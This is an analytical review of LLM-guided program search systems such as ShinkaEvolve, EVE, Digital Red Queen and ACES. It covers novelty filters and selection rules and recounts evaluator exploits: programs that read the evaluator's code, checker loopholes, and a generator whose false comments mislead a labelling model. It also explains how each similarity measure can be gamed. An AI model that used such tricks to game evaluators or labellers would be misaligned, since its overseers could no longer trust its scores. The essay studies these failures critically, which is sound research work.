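The filter's effect on exploits is partly accidental. The first KV cache exploits differed from compliant programs by five characters, so their similarity would almost certainly have been above 0.95. A filter without a judge would have rejected them as near-copies. But if an exploit had already got in, it would also have rejected a repair that put the five characters back. With a judge, the filter may admit the exploit. Removing the slice changes what the program returns, and a judge that detects this should classify the exploit as meaningfully different.

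Lange and colleagues switched the filter off for a set of ten programming-contest problems, on which ShinkaEvolve improved an existing agent's solutions by about 2.3% on average. They remark that its changes stayed close to the original solutions, though they did not test whether the filter would have helped. The software's current defaults are looser than the paper's settings. *Automated Scientific Evolution*, the page for the released package, lists a threshold of 0.99 and no judge model. A threshold of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between two lists, and 0.99 to about 8 degrees, so the default filter rejects only much closer copies.

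### How much an exploit can gain as a parent

ShinkaEvolve offers several rules for choosing parents. The one that Lange and colleagues used in their experiments adapts the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule and gives each program the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(F_i-m)}}\times\frac{1}{1+N_i}$$

Here *F* is the program's score, *m* is the median score on its island and *N* is how many children it has. The slope λ, which ShinkaEvolve sets to 10, controls how sharply the weight rises with the score. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the median.

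The table applies the formula to an island with a median score of 0.8. The last two rows show what happens if a program finds a flaw in the evaluator and scores 100.

| Program | Score | Children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.8 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.500 |
| Strong, often used | 0.9 | 9 | 0.731 | 0.1 | 0.073 |
| Weak, never used | 0.7 | 0 | 0.269 | 1.0 | 0.269 |
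| New exploit | 100 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| Exploit, often used | 100 | 9 | 1.000 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

The weak program is almost four times as likely to become a parent as the strong one, because the search has already tried nine changes to the strong one. The exploit's score is 125 times the median, but its weight is only twice that of a median program with the same number of children. No score can more than double the weight, because the sigmoid never exceeds 1. If weights were proportional to scores, the exploit would be chosen almost every time.

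The cap limits a single exploit but not its descendants as a group. A child that inherits the exploit starts with no children and a score factor of 1. If such descendants make up more than half of an island, the median score becomes the exploit's score. If the exploits then score 2 and the honest programs 0.8, a new exploit has a weight of 0.5, while an honest program with no children has a weight of about 0.000006. The text filter counters this by rejecting close copies, but it doesn't reject copies that differ enough in wording.

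An exploit also has routes into the prompt that bypass the parent weights:

- In the circle-packing run, each prompt included the two highest-scoring programs as examples, whichever parent the search had chosen.
- Every ten generations, a language model summarised the strategies that had worked and added recommendations to later prompts. If it took an exploit for a good strategy, it could pass the idea on without any of the code.
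- ShinkaEvolve draws on several language models and learns which ones to use more often. Before rescaling, it credits a model with *e*^*x* − 1 for improving the score by *x*. An improvement of 0.1 earns about 0.105 and an improvement of 2 earns about 6.4. This formula favours bold changes, and it has no cap, so a model that stumbled on an exploit could receive a large share of the later work.

ShinkaEvolve lets programs move between islands, but the best program on each island has to stay there. Lange and colleagues adopted this rule to keep the islands distinct, but it may also limit the spread of exploits. An exploit that was the best program on its island would stay there, though slightly weaker versions of it could still move.

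The circle-packing checker, which came from OpenEvolve, ignored overlaps of up to one millionth. ShinkaEvolve's best arrangement relied on that allowance and failed an exact check. Lange and colleagues made it valid by shrinking every radius by a hundred-millionth, which lowered the sum of the radii from 2.63598310 to 2.63598284. A separate run with an exact checker reached 2.63597771 but needed more evaluations. The loophole was harmless here, and may even have helped, because there was a valid solution very close to the invalid one. The KV cache programs lost much more when Poudel and colleagues restored the missing slice.

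### The circle-packing comparison

Lange and colleagues tested circle packing with no filter, with the embedding threshold alone, and with both the threshold and a judge. They report "substantial performance gains" from the threshold and "marginal improvements" from adding the judge. They conclude that embeddings measure novelty well enough without another model.

This is weak evidence for a general claim. The description of the experiment omits the number of repeats, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between two versions is due to chance. The experiment also covers only one task, which has a fast, nearly exact evaluator and a score that rises smoothly as the circles grow. The judge was GPT-5 nano, a small model, and a stronger one might have helped more or let more near-copies through.

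Lange and colleagues used the same task to compare rules for choosing parents. Always building on the best program worked well early but soon stalled. Always building on the starting program, without feedback, did worst. The weighted rule did best, and they write that this held "across all tasks", but they show results only for circle packing.

ShinkaEvolve's headline figure is a number of evaluations, which excludes rejected programs because they never reach the evaluator. The language model still uses tokens to write those programs, and the embedding model and the judge use more to check them. The filter is worthwhile if evaluation takes hours, as it does when each program trains a neural network. If evaluation takes a second, the filter may use more compute than it saves.

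### The filter in twelve other searches

Sakarvadia and colleagues tested the filter more widely and counted tokens instead of evaluations. They built 12 simple search systems by combining four ways of prompting for changes with three ways of choosing parents. Each system kept its 15 best candidates. They ran all 12 on five tasks without a filter and with the filter at thresholds of 0.95 and 0.8, with and without a judge. They also tried a filter that removed only exact duplicates.

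The table shows each system's best result, averaged over the 12 systems. Lower is better for the first two tasks and higher is better for the last two. Results on the fifth task, planning data transfers between cloud providers, were almost the same in every version.

| Filter | Job scheduling, cost | Route through 100 cities, length | Circle packing, score | Prompt writing, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
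| None | 91.94 | 1,719 | 2.44 | 53% |
| Exact duplicates only | 93.93 | 1,721 | 2.04 | 52% |
| 0.95 | 95.79 | 1,777 | 2.19 | 53% |
| 0.95 with judge | 95.93 | 1,744 | 2.33 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 91.68 | 1,775 | 2.34 | 52% |
| 0.8 with judge | 94.82 | 1,735 | 2.26 | 51% |

No filter clearly improved on having none, even on circle packing, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. For circle packing, the 95% interval was 2.44 ± 0.08 without a filter and 2.19 ± 0.38 with a threshold of 0.95. The clearest effect was on the route task, where filtering without a judge made the routes about 3% longer at both thresholds. This is probably because a good route improves through small changes, such as swapping two cities, which leave most of the text unchanged. Adding the judge recovered part of the loss, which suggests that it sometimes identified useful small changes.

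These results don't directly contradict the ones for ShinkaEvolve. Sakarvadia and colleagues applied the filter after evaluation, when a candidate was about to enter the population, so it could not save any evaluations. They also used other language models and much simpler systems. They tested whether keeping the population varied leads to better programs, and on these tasks it generally did not. The filters raised the average variety of the candidates on four of the five tasks, though usually only slightly. On circle packing it rose from 0.26 to 0.27, measured as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between candidates.

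The quality of the first few candidates was a better predictor of success. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore used part of the budget on independent proposals, then started the search from the best of them. This raised the final scores of ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and a third system by 2% to 21%. For the 12 simple systems, they also filtered the starting set. A threshold of 0.98 was enough, although it removes little more than duplicates. Stricter filtering made the starting set more varied but lowered its average score, and the later results were worse.

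Sakarvadia and colleagues also found exploits in the cloud-transfer task by reading programs. One program searched the functions that had called it for the evaluator's code, then used that code to test different answers and return the best. Legitimate programs reached scores of about 0.01, while the exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything over 0.015. The judge's instructions would not have helped catch the exploits, since a program that searches for the evaluator differs meaningfully from one that plans data transfers. Discarding high scores after a run also can't undo the influence of any exploits that served as parents during it.

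### Repeated rewriting without selection

This kind of filter is useful only if the language model would otherwise repeat itself. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) measured how often that happens without scoring the programs. A language model rewrote a small program 300 times in a row, starting each time from the latest valid version. The programs steered an agent around a grid, in a language with only a few commands.

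Gurkan and colleagues counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons. A skeleton keeps a program's structure but replaces each command, direction and test with a placeholder. For example, "if there is a wall to the left, turn right, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard ahead, do nothing, otherwise turn left".

The experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, which made 150 chains. In 71% of the chains the model wrote fewer than 100 distinct programs, and in 87% it used fewer than 20 skeletons. Traditional random edits produced about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain, so the small language was not the cause of the low variety. In one chain the model alternated between two programs for most of the 300 steps.

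The wording of the instruction made a large difference. These figures are averages over 30 chains each:

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

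Some of this is just the model following instructions, since a model asked for a small mutation should make a small one. But Gurkan and colleagues found that instructions with similar meanings could lead to very different results. The choice of model mattered too. In the least varied chain, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote six programs that shared one skeleton, and in the most varied, GPT-5 Mini with reasoning wrote 301 programs with 225 different skeletons. They ran only one chain for each pairing of model and instruction, so the ranking of models is tentative.

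Rejecting repeats doesn't make a model produce anything new. In a chain with 20 skeletons, only one rewrite in 15 had a new structure. If the attempts were independent, a system that allowed three attempts per step would find a new structure in about 19% of steps and waste the rest. Changing the instruction helped far more, without extra compute. ShinkaEvolve also uses a mix of models, complete rewrites and prompts that combine two programs, which may increase variety more than the filter does.

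The experiment is limited because real searches use richer languages, and selection may push a model away from the programs it tends to write. Two programs with the same skeleton can also behave quite differently. Detecting this requires comparing what the programs do, as in the Core War experiments.

### Text difference as a training reward

ShinkaEvolve's filter does not reward larger differences. A program passes whether its similarity to its nearest neighbour is 0.2 or 0.94. *EVE* (Heng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making text difference part of a reward that changes a model's weights.

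EVE trains a model that handles both images and text, using two copies of it. One copy, the Challenger, takes a picture and writes a Python program to edit it, plus four sets of parameters for the program. Running the program with each set gives four edited pictures. The other copy, the Solver, must match a set of parameters to its picture or a picture to its parameters. The program's output determines the right answer, so nobody has to label anything.

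The Challenger's reward includes up to 0.2 for correct format, 0.4 for code that runs properly and 0.4 for questions that the Solver gets right about half the time. The Challenger loses up to 0.3 for writing programs that resemble its other programs.

To measure resemblance, Heng and colleagues use BLEU, a score from machine translation that reflects how many short sequences of words two texts share. The Challenger writes four programs for each picture, and the software groups those with similar text. If *p* is the share of the four that fall in a program's group, the diversity reward is

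$$r_{\text{div}}=-\frac{p-p_{\min}}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}$$

Suppose three programs rotate the picture in nearly identical code and a fourth changes the colours. The values of *p* are 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, so the three rotation programs each get −1 and the fourth gets 0. After weighting, each rotation program loses 0.3.

The formula is undefined when all four programs are nearly identical, because *p* is then 1 for each of them and the formula divides zero by zero. Any value the software substitutes would be the same for all four. The training algorithm compares each program's reward with the average for its group, so an equal penalty cancels out and does not push the Challenger toward more variety.

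A program can also get a low BLEU score without doing anything new, because renaming the variables breaks up the sequences it shares with other programs. Heng and colleagues penalise comments in the code to keep the Solver from using them as hints, which also removes one way to pad a program with different words. Another check requires the four edited pictures from a single program to look different from one another, but it doesn't compare pictures across programs, so two programs could make the same edits in different words.

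Heng and colleagues measured the effect of the diversity and difficulty rewards by training an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds with and without them and averaging its accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 68.79 |
| All rewards | 70.48 |
| Without the diversity reward | 69.40 |
| Without the diversity and difficulty rewards | 68.57 |

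The diversity reward accounts for about 1.1 of the 1.7 points gained. Heng and colleagues give one figure for each version and no measure of spread, so part of this could be chance.

Heng and colleagues also checked whether the programs had become more varied in substance. Over the rounds of training, the differences between programs grew, measured by both BLEU and embeddings, and so did the differences between the edited pictures. The pictures are the most useful evidence because renaming variables would not change them. The Challenger also combined operations, such as rotation with mirroring, that were not in its four starting examples. It seems the Challenger did not earn the reward by rewording alone. But the paper reports these measurements only for the full system, which also kept a growing store of example programs and removed similar ones from it, so we can't tell from them how much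 of the variety came from the reward.

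## Core War programs sorted by what they do

ShinkaEvolve's filter compares the text of programs before running them. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead runs each program, which fights others in a game called Core War, and sorts it by what it does. Over time, the winners of separate searches became more alike in their results but not in their text.

### The game

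Core War dates from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, in an assembly-like language called Redcode. A simulator places the warriors at random positions in one shared, circular memory, which usually has 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. It executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior begins with one process, which is a pointer to the instruction it will execute next, and can start more. A process ends if it executes a DAT instruction, and a warrior loses when it has no processes left.

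The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions or its own. Bombers scatter DAT instructions around the memory, where an opponent might execute them. Replicators copy themselves to many places, and scanners look for an opponent before they attack. Scanners tend to beat replicators, replicators tend to beat bombers, and bombers tend to beat scanners, so the three types can't be put in a single ranking.

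Kumar and colleagues scored a warrior *i* in a battle between *N* warriors over *T* steps by

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\times\frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}$$

Here *A* is 1 if a warrior is alive at step τ and 0 if it isn't. At each step, the survivors share a fixed amount of credit equally. Suppose two warriors fight an 80,000-step battle and one dies after 20,000 steps. Each earns 0.25 during the first quarter of the battle, and the survivor earns the remaining 1.5, so the final scores are 1.75 and 0.25. If neither dies, each gets 1. A warrior can therefore earn an average score by being hard to kill, even if it never attacks.

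### Evolving against earlier champions

Digital Red Queen (DRQ) takes its name from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

1. Start with one warrior, written by a person or a language model.
2. Use MAP-Elites to search for a warrior that scores well against it. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and edits existing ones.
3. Add the highest scorer, the round's champion, to the set of opponents.
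4. Search again for a warrior that scores well against the enlarged set, with the earlier champions already in the archive.

The archive sorts warriors by two behaviour descriptors, the number of processes a warrior starts and the number of memory addresses it uses. Both are measured in the simulation, so adding a comment or renaming a variable can't move a warrior to another cell.

The descriptors are related to success. Kumar and colleagues averaged the scores in 1,920 archives and found that warriors with many processes did best, because an opponent has to stop every process to win. Among warriors with few processes, those that used more of the memory did better. They call these averages a rough guide, since each score depends on the opponents at the time.

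### Results against human-written warriors

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds, with one search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human-written warriors.

| Warriors tested | Result against the 294 |
|---|---|
| One warrior straight from the language model | defeats 1.7% on average |
| The best of eight samples | together defeat 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors | together defeat 89.1%, and defeat or tie with 96.3% |
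| One evolved warrior | defeats or ties with 27.9% on average |

The 96.3% means that 283 of the human-written warriors lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. It doesn't fairly measure how much evolution adds to sampling, because the searches ran 294,000 iterations in total and the sampling baseline used only eight samples. The 27.9% shows that the evolved warriors had overfitted. Each had evolved to beat a single opponent, and on average it lost to most of the others.

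Running more rounds reduced this problem. In 96 runs from different starting warriors, the champions' average generality rose from round to round. Generality is the share of 317 unseen human-written warriors that a champion defeats or ties with. One champion, which Kumar and colleagues picked as a strong example, defeated 80.1% of these warriors and tied with another 4.4%. Having each search face up to ten earlier champions instead of one also led to 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

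A growing set of opponents makes it harder to score well by exploiting one opponent's weakness, but it doesn't protect against faults in the simulator, which every battle uses. Kumar and colleagues mention that language models exploited edge cases in the simulator, for example by making a number grow exponentially. They added code to handle these cases but don't say what the warriors had gained from them.

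To test whether the archive mattered, Kumar and colleagues put every warrior in a single cell, so that only the best one survived. The search then found significantly weaker warriors, especially in later rounds, which they attribute to the loss of diversity. But the change also cut the archive from many warriors to one, so the test doesn't show that sorting by processes and memory helped. An archive of the same size that kept the highest scorers, whatever their behaviour, would have been a better comparison.

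### Similar results from different code

Kumar and colleagues compared the champions of the 96 runs by their scores against the human-written warriors, as a measure of behaviour, and by embeddings of their source code. Over the rounds, the scores became more alike across runs, while the embeddings stayed about as varied. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary for general readers, compares this to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats.

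The convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. The fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

It is also hard to tell from a list of scores how a warrior fights. Two warriors that beat the same opponents with different strategies have similar lists. Lists also become similar when warriors are strong enough. Two warriors that each defeat half of their opponents could have opposite results against every opponent, but two that each defeat 95% can differ on at most 10% of them. Some of the convergence may therefore be due only to the champions' improvement.

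The unchanging level of variety in the source code is also hard to interpret, because the code can include names and comments, which affect an embedding but not a battle. The champions' strategies may have been more alike than their embeddings suggest, or more varied than their scores suggest. Comparing what the programs did in memory, step by step, would be more informative.

A linear model could explain 46% of the variation in warriors' generality from their text embeddings alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest using such predictions to discard weak warriors before simulating them. This could save a lot of computing, because measuring generality takes battles against 317 opponents. But it would add another proxy that a search could exploit; for example, a warrior might pass because its comments resembled those of strong warriors.

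### Four language models in one search

*DEI* (Diversity in Evolutionary Inference; Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) extended DRQ to use several language models. GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each ran a separate search with its own archive. After each round, every search sent its champion to the others, which added it to their opponents and, if its cell there was empty, to their archives.

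For comparison, they ran a single search with one model, and four linked searches that all used the same model. Each setup made about 250 model calls per round in total. They then merged the final archives of the four linked searches, keeping the best warrior in each cell. The QD score is the sum of the elites' scores.

| Search | Cells filled | QD score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
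| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four searches with the same model filled no more of the grid than one search did, so merging archives doesn't explain the mixed group's higher coverage. Different models also seem to produce warriors that differ in behavior, not just in wording. In the mixed group, 42% to 48% of the champions a search received belonged in cells it had not filled, compared with 9% to 35% in the single-model groups.

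But one model may have contributed much of the gain. The same-model row appears to combine results from all four models, so readers can't compare the mixed group with the best single model.

The QD scores are less reliable. According to a graph caption in the paper, the same-model group had the highest QD score through the final round, which contradicts the table. According to the text, that group also had better warriors per cell, but dividing the QD scores by coverage puts the mixed group about 13% ahead. A warrior's score also depends on its opponents, and Donaghy and Rastogi don't make clear whether they rescored all the elites against the same opponents.

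They also define one descriptor differently from DRQ, as a "time-space product" of a warrior's code length and lifespan, though they say they kept DRQ's descriptors and used its code. They may have misread the code, since the abbreviation TSP would also fit DRQ's "total spawned processes".

Tests against human-written warriors avoid some of these problems. For all four models, the mixed group's best champions defeated or tied with more of these warriors than the same-model group's did. The lead ranged from 2.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16 for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, there were few runs, and most of the leads were no larger than the variation between runs.

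### Three sorting functions

Core War is too complicated to show exactly how measures of text and behaviour disagree, so this example uses three small functions that sort a list. Function A is a bubble sort, which compares neighbouring items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order.

```
def sort(xs):                                  # function A
    xs = list(xs)
    for i in range(len(xs)):
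        for j in range(len(xs) - 1 - i):
            if xs[j] > xs[j + 1]:
                xs[j], xs[j + 1] = xs[j + 1], xs[j]
    return xs

def sort(values):                              # function B
    out = values[:]
    end = len(out) - 1
    while end > 0:
        k = 0
        while k < end:
            if out[k + 1] < out[k]:
                tmp = out[k]
                out[k] = out[k + 1]
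                out[k + 1] = tmp
            k += 1
        end -= 1
    return out
```

Function B has different names and loops but makes the same comparisons and swaps in the same order. Function C, not shown, is a copy of A with the 1 in the fourth line changed to a 2. It sorts everything except the last item, so it turns (3, 1, 2) into (1, 3, 2).

The similarity of these functions can be measured in several ways. Edit distance counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another. A syntax tree represents a program's structure, such as which steps are inside which loop, and can omit names. An execution trace records the steps a program takes as it runs.

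| Measure | A and B | A and C | Closer pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | about 100 or more | 1 | A and C |
| Syntax tree | different loops, extra variables | one different number | A and C |
| Embedding | probably less similar | probably almost identical | probably A and C |
| Outputs for the six orders of 1, 2 and 3 | the same for all six | the same for two | A and B |
| Trace of comparisons and swaps on three items | identical | three comparisons and one | A and B |

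The remaining pair, B and C, is far apart by every measure.

The embedding row is a guess because it depends on the embedding model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, tested embedding models on pairs like these, covering all four combinations of similar or different text and same or different function. They confirmed the functions by running tests and measured text similarity with CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares syntax trees and data flow. The models struggled to identify which pairs had the same function, though training on such examples improved them.

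Measuring novelty by outputs also has a weakness. A merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and combines them, gives the same output as A for every list, so it wouldn't count as new, and neither would any other correct sorting program. A trace would show the difference, since A makes 499,500 comparisons on 1,000 items and a merge sort makes fewer than 10,000.

### Why testing can't prove that two programs are the same

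Six short lists were enough to show that A and C differ. A mathematical proof can show that A and B agree on every list, but no number of tests can. Sohail and Ali (2025) point out in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* that no automatic procedure can decide whether any two given programs always produce the same output.

To see why, suppose such a procedure existed, and take any program P. One function always returns 0. Another takes a number *x*, runs P for *x* steps, and returns 1 if P has finished by then and 0 otherwise. The two functions agree on every input only if P never finishes. The procedure could therefore determine whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

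A computer can in principle compare two functions on every input if the set of inputs is finite. But there are about 10⁹⁶ lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so in practice it has to test a sample. If the functions differ on one list in a thousand, 100 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the difference.

Different outputs prove that two programs differ, but programs with matching outputs may still differ on untested inputs. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts programs as distinct if their outputs differ on a shared set of tests, and accepts that the tests may miss edge cases because this can only understate the diversity. That is reasonable for measuring diversity, but it would be risky to conclude from matching outputs that a new program is as safe as one someone has already checked, since an exploit might act only on rare inputs.

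### How to game each measure

It is easy to change a program's text without changing what the program does. Adding a 300-character comment to A gives a larger edit distance than the one-character change that broke C. Renaming variables changes the text but not a syntax tree that ignores names. Sohail and Ali give the example of a function that calculates two factorials it never uses. These calculations change both the text and the tree but not the answer.

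Software can undo some of these changes by removing comments, standardising names and deleting calculations that don't affect the result. But as Sohail and Ali note, there are usually infinitely many ways to change an algorithm superficially, so some changes will get past any such clean-up.

A program can game a novelty measure based on outputs by changing them in ways that don't matter. Suppose we measure a sorting program's novelty by its outputs for the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. Even if every output must be one of those six orderings, there are 6⁶, or 46,656, possible combinations of outputs, and only one is correct. Adding a line to A that returns (2, 1, 3) when the input is (3, 1, 2) produces a new behaviour, but no new idea about sorting. Jundt and Helmuth's novelty search had this problem with wrong answers.

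A program can also appear identical to A when it isn't, by storing the correct answers to the six tests and returning other lists unsorted. Choosing new test inputs at random makes both tricks harder, but the search then has to rerun the older programs on the new inputs to compare them.

Traces and resource measurements have similar weaknesses. A sorting function can make comparisons and ignore the results, and a warrior can start processes that do nothing useful. In Core War, useless processes usually hurt a warrior because all its processes share its turns, so the useful ones run more slowly. But if the warrior reaches an empty cell in the archive this way, the archive still accepts it, whatever its score.

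Sohail and Ali reduce the effect of padding by running a program on larger and larger inputs and comparing its memory use at each size with its use at the previous size. The same method works for step counts. Doubling the length of a long list roughly quadruples the comparisons in a bubble sort and slightly more than doubles them in a merge sort. A fixed amount of wasted work hardly affects these ratios, although waste that grows with the list would.

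### Choosing a measure

Comparing programs by their text is better when running them takes a lot of compute and the aim is to avoid testing near-copies. Embeddings also take little compute. Li and colleagues point out that a language model needs *N*(*N* − 1)/2 runs to compare every pair among *N* programs, whereas an embedding model needs only *N*. For 1,000 programs, that is 499,500 runs against 1,000. Comparing texts also helps after a search, for finding the edit that introduced an exploit.

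Outputs are better when programs can do the task in visibly different ways and the inputs represent the task well. They would also have separated the KV cache exploits from compliant programs whose text was almost identical. FunSearch grouped programs by their test scores, which the evaluator had already computed, so its behavioural measure needed no extra computation. If all good programs give the same answer and the aim is to find different methods, a trace or a measurement of resource use is more useful than outputs.

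A single study may also need more than one measure. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) defines a solution's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier solution, but measures that distance differently depending on the task. For equations and heuristics, it compares outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and for prompts, it compares embeddings. For routes between cities, it compares the links in each route and ignores the starting point, so A–B–C–D and C–D–A–B count as the same round trip.

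Text can sometimes stand in for behaviour, but this needs checking for each task. Heng and colleagues conclude that EVE's pictures grew more varied as a direct result of its code growing more varied, but the two rising together during training doesn't establish the cause. In Core War, the text stayed equally varied while the results became less varied, so a search that tracked only text would have missed the change.

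A search can also work without features chosen in advance. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) did this before DRQ in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, using programs that compete in games, including one in which a pursuer chases an evader. Their system uses embeddings to find the archived programs closest to a new one, and a language model then judges whether the new program is novel. If it isn't, the system keeps only the better of the new program and its nearest neighbour. Dharna and colleagues call this a "dimensionless" version of MAP-Elites, because nobody has to specify the axes of a grid. The archive can therefore keep programs that differ in ways the designer didn't think of. However, the embeddings and the model's judgement both depend on the program's text, so a misleading name or comment could affect which programs it is compared with and whether it is judged novel.

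## ACES, where the generator misled the model that sorted its programs

A language model that sorts programs by reading them may rely on the comments instead of the code. ACES (Autotelic CodE Search, where "autotelic" means that the system sets its own goals) writes programming puzzles and sorts them by the skills they require. The Core War archive relied on measurements from the simulator, but ACES used a language model to choose the cell for each puzzle. In early experiments, the model copied its choice from the comments.

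### How ACES fills its archive

In *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) wanted puzzles that were varied and hard but solvable. Each puzzle is a short Python function that takes a proposed answer and returns True if it is right. In one puzzle, the answer must be a string that contains the letter "o" 1,000 times but never twice in a row. A solution is a second function that produces an answer, in this case by repeating "ho" 1,000 times. Running the puzzle function on the solution's output shows whether the solution works.

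The archive is based on MAP-Elites and has a cell for each combination of up to five skills from a list of 20, which makes about 21,700 cells. The skills include recursion, hashing and graph theory.

1. Pick a target cell at random. Most cells are empty, so the target is usually a combination of skills that no puzzle has yet.
2. Find the three filled cells with the most similar combinations, and take one puzzle from each, favouring hard ones.
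3. Show these examples to a language model, the generator, with their skills and difficulty scores. Ask it for five harder puzzles that need exactly the target skills.
4. Have another model, Llama-3-70B, try to solve each new puzzle 50 times, and run every attempt. Discard the puzzle if none of them works.
5. Have a model write a short description of the puzzle without seeing the target skills.
6. Give the puzzle, one working solution and the description to a labeller, a language model that lists the skills involved. Store the puzzle in the matching cell.

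A cell can hold several puzzles, so a new one doesn't have to beat an occupant, as it would in standard MAP-Elites.

If the solver succeeds in *s* of its 50 attempts, the puzzle's difficulty is

$$100\times\left(1-\frac{s}{50}\right),\qquad s\geq 1$$

A puzzle that the solver gets right in 10 of 50 attempts scores 80, and one that it gets right once scores 98, the maximum. The measure is noisy for the hardest puzzles. If the solver's true success rate on a puzzle is 2%, it has about a 36% chance of failing all 50 attempts, in which case ACES discards a good puzzle.

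Pourcel and colleagues argue that this score is harder to game than a model's opinion, because it directly measures what they want to know. They also point out a loophole, though they did not see it exploited. A puzzle could ignore the answer and return True at random one time in 50. ACES would discard about 36% of such puzzles, and most of the rest would score 96 or 98.

The search selected puzzles that Llama-3-70B often failed, so a low success rate for that model was guaranteed. But the final puzzles were hard for other models too. The best of 11 models tested solved 47.3% of them on the first attempt, while GPT-4 Turbo solved 86.6% of HumanEval+, an established benchmark. These models are now old, but the comparison suggests that the search found harder puzzles than people had put in the benchmark.

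The benefit of this variety is less clear. In an early version of the project, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo and rewarded diversity but not difficulty, Pourcel and colleagues trained a small model on the puzzles from each method and tested it on other people's puzzles. The best training set came from the least diverse method, which repeatedly prompted the generator with examples from a fixed collection. They point out that ACES was not designed to do well on this test. But the result means the number of filled cells, even with accurate labels, is a poor guide to how useful the puzzles are for training.

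### Comments that filled the cells

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment that started from only three puzzles. The generator began to put a detailed comment before its code, listing complex skills such as tree traversal, but the code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The labeller repeated the skills listed in the comment, so each puzzle went into the cell that its comment described. Most of the cells filled, and the archive appeared to hold a wide range of sophisticated problems.

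This invented example shows the kind of puzzle involved:

```
# Requires tree traversal, hashing and dynamic programming.
def f(n):
    return n + 3 == 10

def g():
    return 7
```

The code is correct because `f(g())` returns True, but the only skill it requires is subtraction. A labeller that relies on the comment would label it with three advanced skills.

Pourcel and colleagues describe the same problem more briefly and call it "label hacking". They say it happened in preliminary experiments and don't mention the three starting puzzles. Their list has 20 skills where Dharna and colleagues give ten, possibly because the incident involved an earlier list. Neither account reports how many puzzles had false labels, so the only indication of the problem's size is the statement that most cells filled.

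The small starting set probably made the problem worse. The published system starts from 155 puzzles, so one misleading example is far outnumbered by accurate ones. With only three puzzles, a single false comment could soon appear in a large share of the prompts.

### Why correct code and an honest score gave no protection

ACES has to determine whether a puzzle works, how hard it is and which skills it takes. Running the code is enough to determine the first two, and would correctly show that the invented puzzle works and has a difficulty close to zero. But no test compared the skill label with the code, and the label alone determined the puzzle's cell.

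The low difficulty score would not have kept ACES from using the puzzle as an example either. Difficulty affects which puzzle ACES picks from a cell. In a crowded cell, the hardest puzzle is about 148 times as likely to be picked as the easiest, but if a cell holds only one puzzle, ACES picks that puzzle whenever it uses the cell. An easy puzzle with a rare label therefore becomes an example more often than a moderately hard puzzle with a common label.

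These puzzles needed only an unusual label to spread, unlike the KV cache exploits, which needed a high score. A perfect evaluator of correctness and difficulty would therefore have made no difference. MAP-Elites keeps weak programs if they are of a new kind, so it also kept puzzles that only appeared to be of a new kind.

### Whether the generator had to intend it

Dharna and colleagues say the generator deceived the labeller and lied about the skills. The outcome fits that description, but instruction-following and selection are enough to explain it.

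The published prompt asks the generator for a puzzle that requires certain skills and a description of that puzzle. A model that can't write a puzzle combining tree traversal with hashing may still write a description that mentions both, since the prompt lists them. The published prompt doesn't mention a labeller or explain how the system assigns puzzles to cells. If the early prompt was similar, the generator had no information about the model it misled.

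ACES put a simple puzzle in a common cell if its description was accurate and in a rare cell if its description was false. It used puzzles from rare cells as examples more often, and the generator imitated them, including their descriptions. As a result, the generator's prompts filled with examples of simple code with grand descriptions. Because its weights never changed, the generator did not learn to deceive in the way that a model can during reinforcement learning.

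Even random labelling mistakes can outnumber the correct entries in a rare cell. Suppose one new puzzle in 1,000 really needs a certain combination of skills, and the labeller wrongly assigns that combination to one in 200 of the others. After 1,000 puzzles, the cell holds one correct entry and about five wrong ones, although the labeller was right about this combination more than 99% of the time. Pourcel and colleagues write that labels need not be perfect to drive diversity. That is reasonable if the errors are independent, because puzzles modelled on a mislabelled one don't inherit a chance misreading. But the generator can copy a false comment from one puzzle into the next.

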